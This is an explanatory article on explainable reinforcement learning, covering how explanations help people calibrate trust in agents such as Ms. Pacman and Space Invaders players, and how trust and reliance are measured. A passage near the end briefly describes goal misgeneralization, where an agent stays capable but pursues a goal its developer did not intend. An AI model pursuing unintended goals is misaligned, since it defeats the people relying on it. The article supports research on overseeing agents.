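# Using explanations to calibrate trust in AI agents and to choose the right agent for a task

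## What does it mean to trust an agent the right amount?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a program that plays video games, drives a car or carries out tasks on a computer. Developers can often build several agents for the same job, and these may behave quite differently. For example, one driving agent might save time while another stays farther from other cars. Which agent someone should use depends on what they want done, and they can only choose well if they have a fair idea of how each one behaves.

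Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning produce clips, pictures and sentences to try to show people what an agent does and what influences its decisions. Some also test whether people who see this material come to trust each agent about as much as it deserves. It isn't obvious what it means for an agent to deserve a certain amount of trust, so it helps to consider a specific agent first.

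### An agent that plays Ms. Pacman

Many of the experiments use the Atari version of the arcade game Ms. Pacman. The player steers Ms. Pacman through a maze full of pills while ghosts chase her, and she loses a life when a ghost catches her. According to *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021), an ordinary pill is worth 10 points and a power pill 50. A power pill also turns the ghosts blue for a while, and Ms. Pacman can eat blue ghosts for 200 points, then 400, 800 and 1,600. Eating four in a row therefore brings 3,000 points, as much as 300 ordinary pills. A cherry that sometimes moves through the maze is worth 100. A player who wants a high score therefore has much more reason to hunt ghosts than one who only wants to stay alive.

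The *state* is the situation the agent is in at one moment. For the agents that Huber and colleagues trained, a state consisted of the last four frames of the screen, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. A state needed more than one frame because a single frame does not show which way a ghost is moving. The *policy*, or "strategy" in everyday language, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. This is written $\pi(s) = a$, where the policy $\pi$ takes in a state $s$ and returns an action $a$, such as "left". Some policies return a probability for each action instead.

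In reinforcement learning, the developer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each state. The agent learns its policy by trial and error, adjusting it to collect as much reward as it can over time. The obvious reward function for Ms. Pacman is the increase in the game's score, but the developer can choose another.

Because the total is what counts, the agent needs some estimate of what a move will bring later on. The *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes that action in the current state and follows its policy from then on. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule by which one common method, Q-learning, improves the estimate after every move:

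$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent just received and $s'$ is the state it is now in. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much a single experience changes the estimate.

Suppose there is a power pill to the left, and the agent's Q-value for "left" is 60. The agent goes left, receives 50 points, and lands in a state where the best action has a Q-value of 200 because blue ghosts are now nearby. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the new estimate is 60 + 0.1 × (50 + 0.9 × 200 − 60) = 77. If the same thing keeps happening, the estimate climbs towards 230, far above the 50 points for the pill itself. An agent can therefore learn to head for power pills because of the ghosts, without a hand-written rule.

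### Trust that matches what the agent can do

The usual definition of well-placed trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. (Its meaning of "agent" is broader than the one above and includes other people.) Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust.

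Their review describes real cases of both. In a case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit the machines could have provided.

In both cases, people had to decide whether to leave a single machine in charge. Someone choosing between several agents needs more than a sensible overall level of trust, and two more of Lee and See's terms are useful here. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a user trusts an excellent agent and a poor one both at about six out of ten, resolution is low and the user has little basis for choosing between them. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular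 function or moment, instead of to the system as a whole.

Specificity matters because the definition refers to the goals of the person trusting the agent, and an agent can be more capable for one goal than for another. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained several Ms. Pacman agents with different reward functions. One survived for about 6,490 steps on average and scored 944 points, while another lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036. The first agent deserves a lot of trust from someone who wants a long game but rather little from someone who wants a high score.

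Hoffman and colleagues object to the idea of calibrating trust. In *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a later version of their influential 2018 guide to evaluating explanations, they argue that the metaphor treats trust as a single state that settles towards one stable, ideal value. In practice, they say, people hold a mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust, which changes with the task and with experience. This seems right as a description of people, and it is a good reason to be wary of any study that reduces trust to one number at the end of a session. It is less of a problem for the definition, because Lee and See allow for trust that varies by function and over time. One can still ask whether a person's trust in this agent for this task, at this moment, is about right.

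### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action

People's feelings about an agent can differ from how they use it, so Lee and See reserve "trust" for the attitude and "reliance" for the behaviour, such as switching an autopilot on or leaving it on. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs about the automation shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. Circumstances often prevent reliance even when an operator trusts a machine and intends to use it. The operator may have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Operators who are very confident in their own skill may also prefer to do the job themselves, whatever they think of the machine.

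*Misuse* is relying on automation when one should not, and *disuse* is rejecting automation that would have helped. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse. But trust only loosely predicts reliance, so a person's answers to a trust questionnaire are weak evidence of what they will do.

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) illustrates the difference between saying you trust an agent and relying on it. Participants searched the buildings of a simulated town with a robot, which scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. Putting on or taking off protective gear took about 30 seconds. Entering a dangerous building without it meant a fatal injury in the simulation, and the team had to search the whole town again. Participants who walked in unprotected after hearing "safe" were relying on the robot, whatever they later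 wrote about trusting it. Wang and colleagues recorded both stated trust and compliance with the robot's advice.

They also say that, ideally, people should leave a task to the robot when it is better suited to the task than they are, and otherwise do it themselves. The same principle applies to choosing between agents, because relying on an agent always means choosing it over an alternative. Here the alternative is the person's own effort, but elsewhere it may be a second agent with a different strategy.

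### Why not just look at the score, or watch?

The developer knows the agent's reward function and can measure how well the agent does. Perhaps users would not need explanations if the developer published the reward function and the measurements.

The reward function fixes the agent's goal only indirectly. The game's own score, for instance, contains no penalty for dying. The agents that Huber and colleagues trained on it in 2021 still had a reason to avoid ghosts, because a player who has been eaten collects no more points. To reward another agent for power pills alone, they gave it a reward whenever the score rose by between 50 and 99 points in one step. They used a range because Ms. Pacman always eats at least one ordinary pill just before she reaches a power pill. That rule doesn't specify which route the agent takes or how close it goes to a ghost. The agent learns this during training,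 and as Huber and colleagues note in their 2023 paper, the resulting strategy may not be what people expect even when it is the best possible one for that reward function.

A small change to an agent's reward function can produce very odd behaviour. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different reward functions. The first received a point for each ordinary pill, and the second a point for each power pill and each blue ghost. The third gained half a point for every step it stayed alive, while the fourth lost half a point, which gave it an incentive to get Ms. Pacman killed as fast as possible. Someone who saw the fourth agent run into a ghost would probably think it was a bad player, even though its reward function encourages it to do this.

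A published score has a different weakness because it covers only what the developer measured. For example, a user who cares about survival learns little from a table of points.

The remaining option is to watch the agent, but nobody can go through all the states that could arise, since a single state of the kind described above consists of 28,224 pixel values. Any sample of states may also miss the ones that matter. Huber and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car on a highway where nothing happens. The footage may be representative, but a viewer still learns almost nothing about what the car does when another car swerves into its lane.

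Even the right moment can be hard to interpret. In a scene from the 2023 paper, Ms. Pacman does not take the shortest path to a pill while a ghost is nearby. The agent may be avoiding the ghost, or it may have failed to recognise the shortest path. A user needs to know which in order to predict what it will do next time, but the clip is compatible with both. Huber and colleagues produced a second version of the scene without the ghost, in which the agent does take the short path, which suggests the ghost was the reason.

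### Kinds of explanation

Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining such agents and found no agreed way of sorting the methods. Two distinctions recur, though. One is how much of the agent's behaviour the explanation covers, and the other is when the explanation is produced.

- A global explanation covers the agent's behaviour as a whole, as when a policy summary shows a short set of clips.
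- A local explanation covers one decision in one state, as when a saliency map marks the parts of the screen that most influenced a move.
- A built-in (or intrinsic) explanation comes with the agent, because its developers gave the policy a form that people can read; *TREX* (2026) mentions decision trees as an example.
- A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that someone applies after training, typically to a neural network that is too complex to read.

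The scene with the missing ghost is a counterfactual explanation because it shows a slightly changed state in which the agent would have acted differently. It is local, since it explains a single decision, and post-hoc, since the method works on an already trained agent. Reward decomposition splits the agent's expected reward into named parts, such as the reward from pills and the reward from ghosts. It is also local, but it is built in, because developers have to design the agent and its reward function for it.

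Post-hoc methods are practical because they work on agents that already exist, but their explanations come from outside the policy and can be wrong about it. Huber and colleagues (2023) cite earlier doubts about whether saliency maps faithfully reflect an agent's internal reasoning. A clear, persuasive but false explanation would make a person's trust a worse match for what the agent can do.

### Two aims for explanations

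*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes what a good explanation should achieve. A user starts with some instruction and forms a *mental model*, an idea of how the system works and what it will do. Experience, including explanations from the system, refines that model. A better mental model should lead to better performance with the system and more appropriate trust and reliance. For trust to be appropriate, users should learn whether, when and why to trust a system, and also when to mistrust it, so an explanation that lowers someone's trust in a weak agent succeeds.

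Hoffman and colleagues proposed this sequence as a hypothesis and gave reasons for caution. People sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so someone can be satisfied with an explanation and still have a poor mental model. People can also perform well without understanding a system well. In an older experiment with a simulated industrial process, participants could control the process well even though their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect. In *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman and colleagues called their diagram of the sequence "deficient" as a psychological model but kept it as a guide to what to measure.

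Huber and colleagues (2023) defined the two aims for agents as tasks a person can be asked to do. A good mental model means understanding which strategy an agent pursues, and calibrated trust means being able to pick the agent that fits a given task. In their experiment, people who saw counterfactual explanations from the paper's new method understood the agents' strategies better than people who saw none, but were no better at choosing between the agents.

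## How does choosing a fitting agent differ from spotting a defective one?

In the same 2023 paper, Huber and colleagues say that choosing a fitting agent is more complex than identifying a defective one, and that earlier work on counterfactual explanations for agents that play from the screen had not gone beyond the latter. An explanation that exposes a broken agent may be useless to someone choosing between two working agents, so success at the first task is weak evidence of success at the second.

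### Three judgments about agents

Someone comparing agents may want to know whether one of them is broken, which one is better overall, or which one suits the task at hand. $V(\text{agent}, \text{task})$ denotes how well an agent does a task. In Ms. Pacman, $V$ could be the agent's average score if the task is to score points, or the average number of steps it survives if the task is to stay alive.

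As a first approximation, a defective agent does worse than a working one on any task, so a person can reject it without knowing how it will be used.

To decide which agent is better overall, one has to combine results from several tasks into a single figure, for instance a weighted sum. The comparison is easy when one agent does better on every task, as one would expect if two agents differ only in how much training they had. Otherwise the answer depends on the weights.

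The fitting agent is the one with the highest $V$ for the task at hand:

$$\text{fitting agent}(\text{task}) = \arg\max_{\text{agent}} V(\text{agent}, \text{task})$$

The ranking of the same agents can reverse when the task changes. The three Ms. Pacman agents that Huber and colleagues trained, two of which appeared earlier, are a clear example. The averages below are from 50 games per agent.

| Agent | Reward in training | Mean score | Mean steps survived |
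|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | The game's own score | 2,035.6 | 708 |
| Power-pill | Power pills only | 1,488.0 | 696 |
| Fear-ghosts | 1 for each step without dying to a ghost | 944.4 | 6,490 |

The fear-ghosts agent survives about nine times as long as the blue-ghost agent but scores less than half as much. The blue-ghost agent collects about 2.9 points per step, and the fear-ghosts agent about 0.15. Neither agent is defective, and which one is better depends on whether the goal is points or survival.

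Which of these two agents is better overall depends on how much weight points and survival each get, and choosing those weights amounts to defining the task. Suppose we express each result as a share of the best result in its column. The blue-ghost agent gets 1.00 for points and 0.11 for survival, while the fear-ghosts agent gets 0.46 and 1.00. With equal weights, the fear-ghosts agent wins by 0.73 to 0.55. The blue-ghost agent wins if points count for more than about 62% of the total.

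A specialist can look like a poor agent when nobody has measured its speciality. The power-pill agent does worse than the blue-ghost agent in both columns, although the gap in survival is only 12 steps, which Huber and colleagues considered too small to count when they scored people's choices. But its developers rewarded it for eating power pills, and the table has no column for that. It may well be the best of the three at it.

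### An agent that could not see its own ship

The best-known experiment on spotting a defective agent with counterfactual explanations is in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021). It used two agents that played Space Invaders, an Atari game in which a ship at the bottom of the screen exchanges fire with approaching aliens and takes cover behind three barriers. One agent was normal, and the other never saw its own ship because the researchers masked that part of the screen.

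The researchers wanted a flaw that people could not spot by watching, so they tried hiding different parts of the screen from the agent. An agent that saw only half the screen played only in that half. An agent that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned during training where they stand. The researchers couldn't train an agent to play well if it couldn't see the aliens. The agent that could not see its own ship needed a long training run of 160 million game steps, but it ended up with almost the same average score as the normal agent.

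The explanations were counterfactual ones, in the form of slightly altered game frames. To produce each frame, a program started from $z$, a compressed version of the numbers from which the agent computes its action, and looked for the nearest point at which the agent would prefer some other action $a'$:

$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z'} \lVert z - z' \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{a} \pi(a \mid z') = a'$$

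$\pi(a \mid z')$ is the probability the agent assigns to action $a$. A neural network then generated a frame to match the new action probabilities. If an agent cannot see its ship, moving the ship does not change its actions. In the altered frames for the flawed agent, the ship never moved.

Olson and colleagues recruited 60 people who were not experts in machine learning, about half of them undergraduates, and split them into two groups of 30. Everyone played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent playing a full game. The researchers then told participants that one agent had malfunctioning sensors, and asked which agent it was and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

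Participants then looked at 20 frames, ten from each agent, in random order. Next to each frame they saw an altered frame and a picture highlighting the differences, and they ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. Finally, they saw a chart totaling their ticks for each agent and answered the original questions again.

One group saw the generated frames. The comparison group saw real frames, which a program chose by searching 25 million stored game steps for the most similar moment at which the agent had taken a different action.

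| Which agent is flawed? | Generated frames: before | Generated frames: after | Real frames: before | Real frames: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Wrong | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Can't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

In the group that saw generated frames, the share of correct answers rose from 57% to 90%. Nobody in either group had named the actual flaw after watching the videos, but by the end 60% of those who saw generated frames could. In the comparison group, the share of correct answers fell from 63% to 47%, though a drop of that size could be chance in a group of 30. Only 17% of the comparison group named the flaw, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing both answers. Even so, every participant in both groups said the explanations were useful.

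The real frames failed because even the most similar moment in the store often differed in many ways at once. In one example for the flawed agent, the ship had moved, which hid the only relevant clue.

The improvement is large, and practice alone is unlikely to explain it, since the comparison group had the same practice and got worse. But the study gave people a lot of help. They knew that exactly one agent had a faulty sensor, they chose from four possible faults, and the researchers asked them about the relevant clue 20 times and tallied their answers. Some participants said that the chart had influenced them most. Someone who receives a new agent without being told that it has a fault would have a harder job.

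### What an agent ignores and how it reacts

To find the flawed agent, people only had to notice what never changed. They could ignore whether the ship moved left or right in the normal agent's frames, and which action the change was meant to produce.

A later test by Huber and colleagues supports this. They generated altered frames with the 2021 method, fed them back to the same two Space Invaders agents and checked whether the agents now took the intended action. The agents did so in only 17% to 18% of cases, which is roughly chance level in a game with six actions. The test was somewhat harsh, because the agents normally receive four successive frames and here they got one frame four times, but Huber and colleagues' own method did much better under the same conditions. The 2021 frames seem to have been mostly wrong about how a change would affect the agent's next move, yet they helped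 27 out of 30 people find the flawed agent.

Frames like these would be far less useful for choosing between the Ms. Pacman agents. All three agents see the whole screen, so there is no ignored object to find. If an altered frame shows a ghost in a different place, the viewer learns that ghosts matter to the agent, but an agent that hunts ghosts and one that flees them would both react to a ghost that moves. The viewer has to learn *how* the ghost affects the agent: whether the agent turns away when the ghost comes closer, and whether it does the opposite when the ghost is blue. Huber and colleagues likewise say that explanations for these harder tasks must convey how objects need to change, as well as which ones.

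To choose between agents, a viewer who understands that one of them runs from ghosts still has to work out how that affects the score. This depends on the rules of the game, such as the high reward for eating blue ghosts, and an explanation of the agent's decisions may not include those rules. To work out $V(\text{agent}, \text{task})$ from an explanation, people need to know what the agent responds to, how it responds, and what results that behaviour brings in that environment. In the Space Invaders study, they needed to know only what the agent responds to.

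Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two tasks by audience. In debugging, developers check an agent or investigate a fault, while in teaming, people and agents work together. They write that an explanation designed for debugging will help a researcher but will not help end users calibrate their trust, though they offer this as an example and do not test it. Olson and colleagues' results fit this claim poorly, because their participants were laypeople and their intended audience was end users checking an agent before accepting it. Laypeople can find a defect with the right explanation. Whether the same explanation helps them choose an agent depends more on the question they have to answer than on who they are.

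### A larger test with safe and unsafe agents

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested 270 people on a similar problem in *xSRL*, first released in December 2024. Their agent had to reach a goal in a simulated environment without hitting obstacles or walls. An attacker could force it to take harmful actions at risky moments, and attacks at half of these moments reduced its safety by about 72%. Participants compared this unprotected agent with one that had a safety mechanism, both under the same attack. In two of the study's three safety mechanisms, a separate safety policy takes over whenever the estimated risk of the agent's next action is too high. In the third, a single policy learns the task and safety together.

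There were also three kinds of explanation:

- The local explanation gave two numbers for selected risky states, namely the reward and the risk that the agent could expect from then on.
- The global explanation was a diagram of the agent's behaviour, which grouped similar states together and connected the groups with arrows for the agent's actions.
- The xSRL explanation added the two numbers to the diagram.

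There were nine groups of 30 people, one for each combination of the three explanations and three safety mechanisms. Participants also watched videos in which the agent succeeded without an attack, failed under attack, and succeeded under attack with the safety mechanism.

When asked which agent was safer, 70% of people given the local explanation chose correctly, compared with 84% for the global explanation and 81% for the combination. The share who chose correctly in individual groups ranged from 40% to 93%. People seem to choose better with an overview of the agent's behaviour than with numbers for a few moments, but adding the numbers to the overview made no clear difference.

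It is hard to tell how much the explanations contributed, because every group received one. The videos had already shown the unprotected agent failing and the protected one succeeding, so participants could have picked the safer agent without understanding either. Shefin and colleagues themselves think the diagrams helped because they let people follow the agent from start to finish and see whether it reached the goal.

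Other results from the study support this. Participants also had to say what an agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. One group with local explanations got 74% of these answers right for the protected agent, but only 40% of the group identified it as the safer one, which is below chance. Another group, which saw the same kind of explanation for an agent with a different safety mechanism, got 69% right, and 93% chose the safer agent. Each figure comes from just 30 people, but these results show no sign that better answers led to better choices.

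The study extends the earlier work on defects to a new environment and more people. It does not test whether people can choose a fitting agent, because users who care about safety and users who care about reaching the goal should make the same choice. The attack hurt the unprotected agent most, both in how safely it behaved and how close it got to the goal.

### When does a strategy count as a defect?

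So far, a defective agent has meant one that does worse on every task. The Space Invaders agent doesn't quite fit this definition, because it scored almost as well as the normal one on the only task anyone measured. The agent that could not see the barriers is an even clearer case, because its faulty sensor didn't hurt its performance as long as the barriers stayed where they were. If a new version of the game moved them, it would presumably do worse.

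A defective agent is better defined as one that never outperforms the working agent and does worse under at least some conditions that matter. This covers faults that stay hidden until conditions change, which an agent can have even if it scores well.

The new definition still depends on which conditions matter, and to whom. A small study in *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) shows how easily a preference can be mistaken for a fault. Thirteen graduate students looked for the event that made a simulated driving agent change its behaviour. Eight could search for clips by describing a situation, and five watched a ready-made selection. One agent drove normally until the event occurred and then tried to collide with other cars. Another went from driving normally to favouring the top lane.

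The researchers call both agents faulty. Trying to crash is a fault on any ordinary trip, but favouring the top lane is harmless to a passenger who doesn't care about lanes and useful to one who wants that lane. One participant looked for situations where the lane-changing agent might crash, and the experimenter had to explain that the change in behaviour was not necessarily a collision. By the end, four of the eight participants who could search and one of the five who could not had found the exact event that set off the collisions. The groups are too small for a firm comparison. Participants also only had to identify *when* the behaviour changed, which they could do without deciding whether the change was bad.

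Developers face the same ambiguity. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a benchmark in which a language model repairs deliberately broken agents with the help of different explanation methods. They have published the design but no results yet. An explanation method earns credit according to how much of the lost performance the repair restores:

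$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

$P$ is the agent's performance on one fixed task. A score of 0 means the repair achieved nothing, and 1 means the agent performs as well as it would have without the fault.

Several of the planned faults would count as strategies elsewhere. In one, an agent collects treasure on a small grid, and the researchers cut the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5. It then makes sense for the agent to stay near the small treasures, which are worth 1. Huber and colleagues also changed the reward function to create their power-pill and fear-ghosts agents, but they treated the results as two different strategies. In the benchmark, researchers can call the change a malfunction because the task is already defined.

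Another planned fault is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. Each extra step then cuts a treasure's value to less than a third, so the agent prefers a treasure worth 1 to a treasure worth 10 that is two steps farther away (10 × 0.3² = 0.9). This is a bad policy if the agent has plenty of time. But if the game had a 70% chance of ending at every step, 0.3 would be the right discount factor, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would make mistakes.

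Two other items on the list contain no programming error. In one, an agent learns to cool a data centre in summer and then has to cool it in winter. Its $V$ is high for one season and low for the other. One could call this a defect or a poor fit, and the values of $V$ would be the same.

The overlap matters most when an agent pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. Rachum and colleagues note that several of their faults are cases of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but uses its abilities for the wrong goal. A typo can cause a similar problem. Two of the Ms. Pacman agents that Towers and colleagues trained, one that tries to survive and one that tries to die, had reward functions that differed only by a minus sign. A developer who typed the minus sign by accident would get the agent that tries to die instead of the intended survivor.

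For that developer the agent is defective, but it is good at what it does and would suit anyone who wanted the game to end quickly. The method that worked in Space Invaders would probably miss the problem, because this agent has no faulty sensor and has good reason to pay attention to ghosts. To find the problem, a person would have to notice that the agent heads towards the ghosts and work out what it gains by doing so. Finding this kind of defect takes the same understanding of an agent's strategy as choosing a fitting agent.

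## How can an experiment tell whether trust is calibrated?

To find out whether trust matches what an agent can do, researchers have to measure both. They can often measure the agent's ability easily, for instance by having it play 50 games. Trust is harder to measure, and the result depends a good deal on the method.

### Trust questionnaires

The easiest method is to ask people to rate an agent's qualities, such as reliability, on a scale of, say, one to five. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) did this with 120 people and separately tested how well they understood the agent.

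The agent played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train an army and attack each other. Participants watched five 15-second clips and could ask why the agent had taken one action or not taken another. One group of 30 received causal explanations, such as that the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks because more supply depots would help it destroy enemy units and buildings. The other groups received more detailed causal explanations, simpler explanations that only named a relevant variable, or no explanation.

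Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would therefore get 8 points out of 16.

| Explanation | Mean prediction score |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

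The causal group did significantly better than the relevant-variable group and the group without explanations. The groups did not differ significantly on the trust questionnaire, which covered whether the agent seemed predictable, reliable and safe and whether people had confidence in it. Madumal and colleagues had expected better understanding to promote trust. They suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that it was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

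The study cannot settle this, because it used one agent and set no standard for how much trust that agent deserved.

Tim Miller, who co-wrote the study, later made this into a general criticism in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022). He argues that most studies ask people to rate their trust in a system and treat an increase as a success, usually without knowing whether people should trust it. Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and distrust is warranted if the system's lack of trustworthiness causes it. To test for this, researchers have to vary how trustworthy the system is, for instance by adding random errors to a copy of an agent. A good explanation should then raise trust in the better version or lower it in the worse one. A position paper, *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020), had already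 objected to using trust as a measure and called designing explanations to maximise it a form of "metric hacking".

Miller's other objection is that questionnaires only capture what people say about their trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Miller still recommends using questionnaires, since it would be a problem if an explanation made people rely on a system they felt they could not trust.

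### Why average trust is the wrong measure

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose people decide whether to delegate a task to an agent, and they should delegate only if the agent is good. Half of them get a good agent and half get a bad one.

| Invented example | Delegate to good agent | Delegate to bad agent | Average delegation | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
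| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Explanation X | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Explanation Y | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Explanation X raises delegation to both agents by 20 percentage points. People reject the good agent less often but accept the bad one more often, so they make as many mistakes as before. Explanation Y halves the number of mistakes without changing average delegation. A study that compared average delegation would rank X above Y, and a study that tested only the good agent would find no difference between them.

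Explanation X can still be useful if most agents are good. If nine out of ten are, it raises the share of right decisions from 60% to 76%. But persuading people to delegate more often would work just as well. And if nine out of ten agents were bad, explanation X would lower the share to 44%.

A real experiment on advice from AI systems that combine several kinds of data had a similar result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people follow the advice more often, and the increase was not measurably different for correct and incorrect advice. The overall share of decisions in which people relied on the AI appropriately still rose, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns against taking this rise as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

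### Choosing between two agents

In an agent comparison task, people see how two agents behave and choose which one should act for them. Huber and colleagues used one in 2021 to measure appropriate trust. Participants watched videos of two Ms. Pacman agents at a time and picked the one they wanted to play on their behalf. They compared all three pairs of three agents and earned 10 cents for each correct choice, on top of a base payment of $4.

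The bonus gives people something to lose, which Miller considers essential because trust involves accepting a risk. He cites evidence that even one-dollar stakes affect people's behavior in economic games. He also warns that such results are weak evidence about high-stakes decisions.

Researchers can score these choices only if they know which agent is better. Huber and colleagues recorded each agent for 10,000 steps and compared the agents' average scores. This works if the gap is large enough to matter and the participants have the same goal in mind as the researchers.

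Huber and colleagues also hid the game score in the videos, since participants could otherwise have used it to judge the agents. The task therefore measures what people learn from an agent's behaviour, but not how well they would choose in practice, when they might also have the scores.

Another difficulty is that a guesser gets 1.5 of the three pairs right on average, and someone who ranks the three agents at random has a one in six chance of getting every pair right. One person's result is therefore almost meaningless. The groups in this study had about 33 people each, and even if everyone in a group of 33 guessed, the group's average would usually fall between 1.2 and 1.8.

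A deeper problem is that a correct choice shows only that the user ranked the agents correctly. Suppose one agent succeeds 70% of the time and another 40%, but a user believes the figures are 95% and 80%. The user picks the better agent and earns the bonus, but overtrusts both. If the user could succeed 75% of the time alone, they would wrongly hand the task to the better agent.

Conversely, a user with almost perfectly calibrated trust can still pick the wrong agent. If the agents succeed 52% and 50% of the time and the user believes the rates are 50% and 51%, the user will pick the second agent, even though the first is better.

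The task is a good test of whether people can choose the right agent, because someone who must use one of the two only needs to know which is better. It doesn't test calibrated trust well, because it shows which agent people trust more but not whether they trust either one too much.

### Delegating or doing it oneself

An experiment can test the level of trust by giving people an alternative whose quality does not depend on the agents. Miller describes a design in which each participant gets to know one agent and then decides, for each task, whether to rely on it or work alone. Different participants get agents of different quality. They do not see the agent's answer before they decide, so they cannot just check whether it is right.

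In the example above, this would expose the user who overtrusts the 70% agent. It would not expose someone who believes the agent succeeds 80% of the time but who would succeed 50% of the time alone, because delegating is still the right decision. Each decision shows only whether a person expects the agent to do better or worse than they would.

As with Lee and See's operators, that comparison depends on how confident people are in their own skill. Some people may also delegate to save effort, or play themselves because they enjoy the game. Researchers therefore need to measure how well participants do alone, and preferably how well they think they do.

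### Accepting and rejecting advice

People often keep the final decision and use an AI system as an adviser. For this situation, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that have since become common. A person first answers a question alone, then sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often people accept correct advice after getting the answer wrong themselves. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often they stick to a correct answer when the advice is wrong:

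$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\sum_i \text{CAIR}_i}{\sum_i \text{CA}_i} \qquad\qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_i \text{CSR}_i}{\sum_i \text{IA}_i}$$

$\text{CA}_i$ is 1 if the person's first answer to question $i$ is wrong and the advice is correct, and $\text{CAIR}_i$ is 1 if both of these hold and the final answer is correct. $\text{IA}_i$ is 1 if the first answer is correct and the advice is wrong, and $\text{CSR}_i$ is 1 if both of these hold and the final answer is correct. Each variable is 0 otherwise. If someone's first answer is wrong and the AI's advice is correct on eight questions, and they switch to the correct answer on six, their RAIR is 6/8, or 75%.

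Both measures require people to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Without that first answer, researchers cannot tell whether someone who agrees with the AI followed its advice or would have given the same answer anyway. A simpler measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people end up agreeing with. It does not require a first answer, but it also counts mistakes that people would have made on their own.

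Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, selected so that the AI was right about half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw which words had influenced it most.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
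| Questionnaire trust (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The rise in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the other differences could easily be due to chance. A study that used only the questionnaire would have found no effect. Across both groups, people with higher trust ratings had a higher RAIR but a lower RSR, so they accepted more of both the good and the bad advice, much as people did with explanation X.

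The high RSR may show only that people tended to keep their first answer, although Schemmer and colleagues take it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice even without highlighted words. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who did not stick to a correct answer must have switched to the AI's wrong one. People who saw only the verdict switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time and to correct advice 29.6% of the time, so they kept their first answer about as often when the advice was right as when it was wrong. With highlighted words, they switched to wrong advice 30.6% of the time and to correct advice 38.9% of the time. The gap grew from 1.5 to 8.3 points, which would be a real improvement in telling correct advice from wrong, but each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the growth could be chance.

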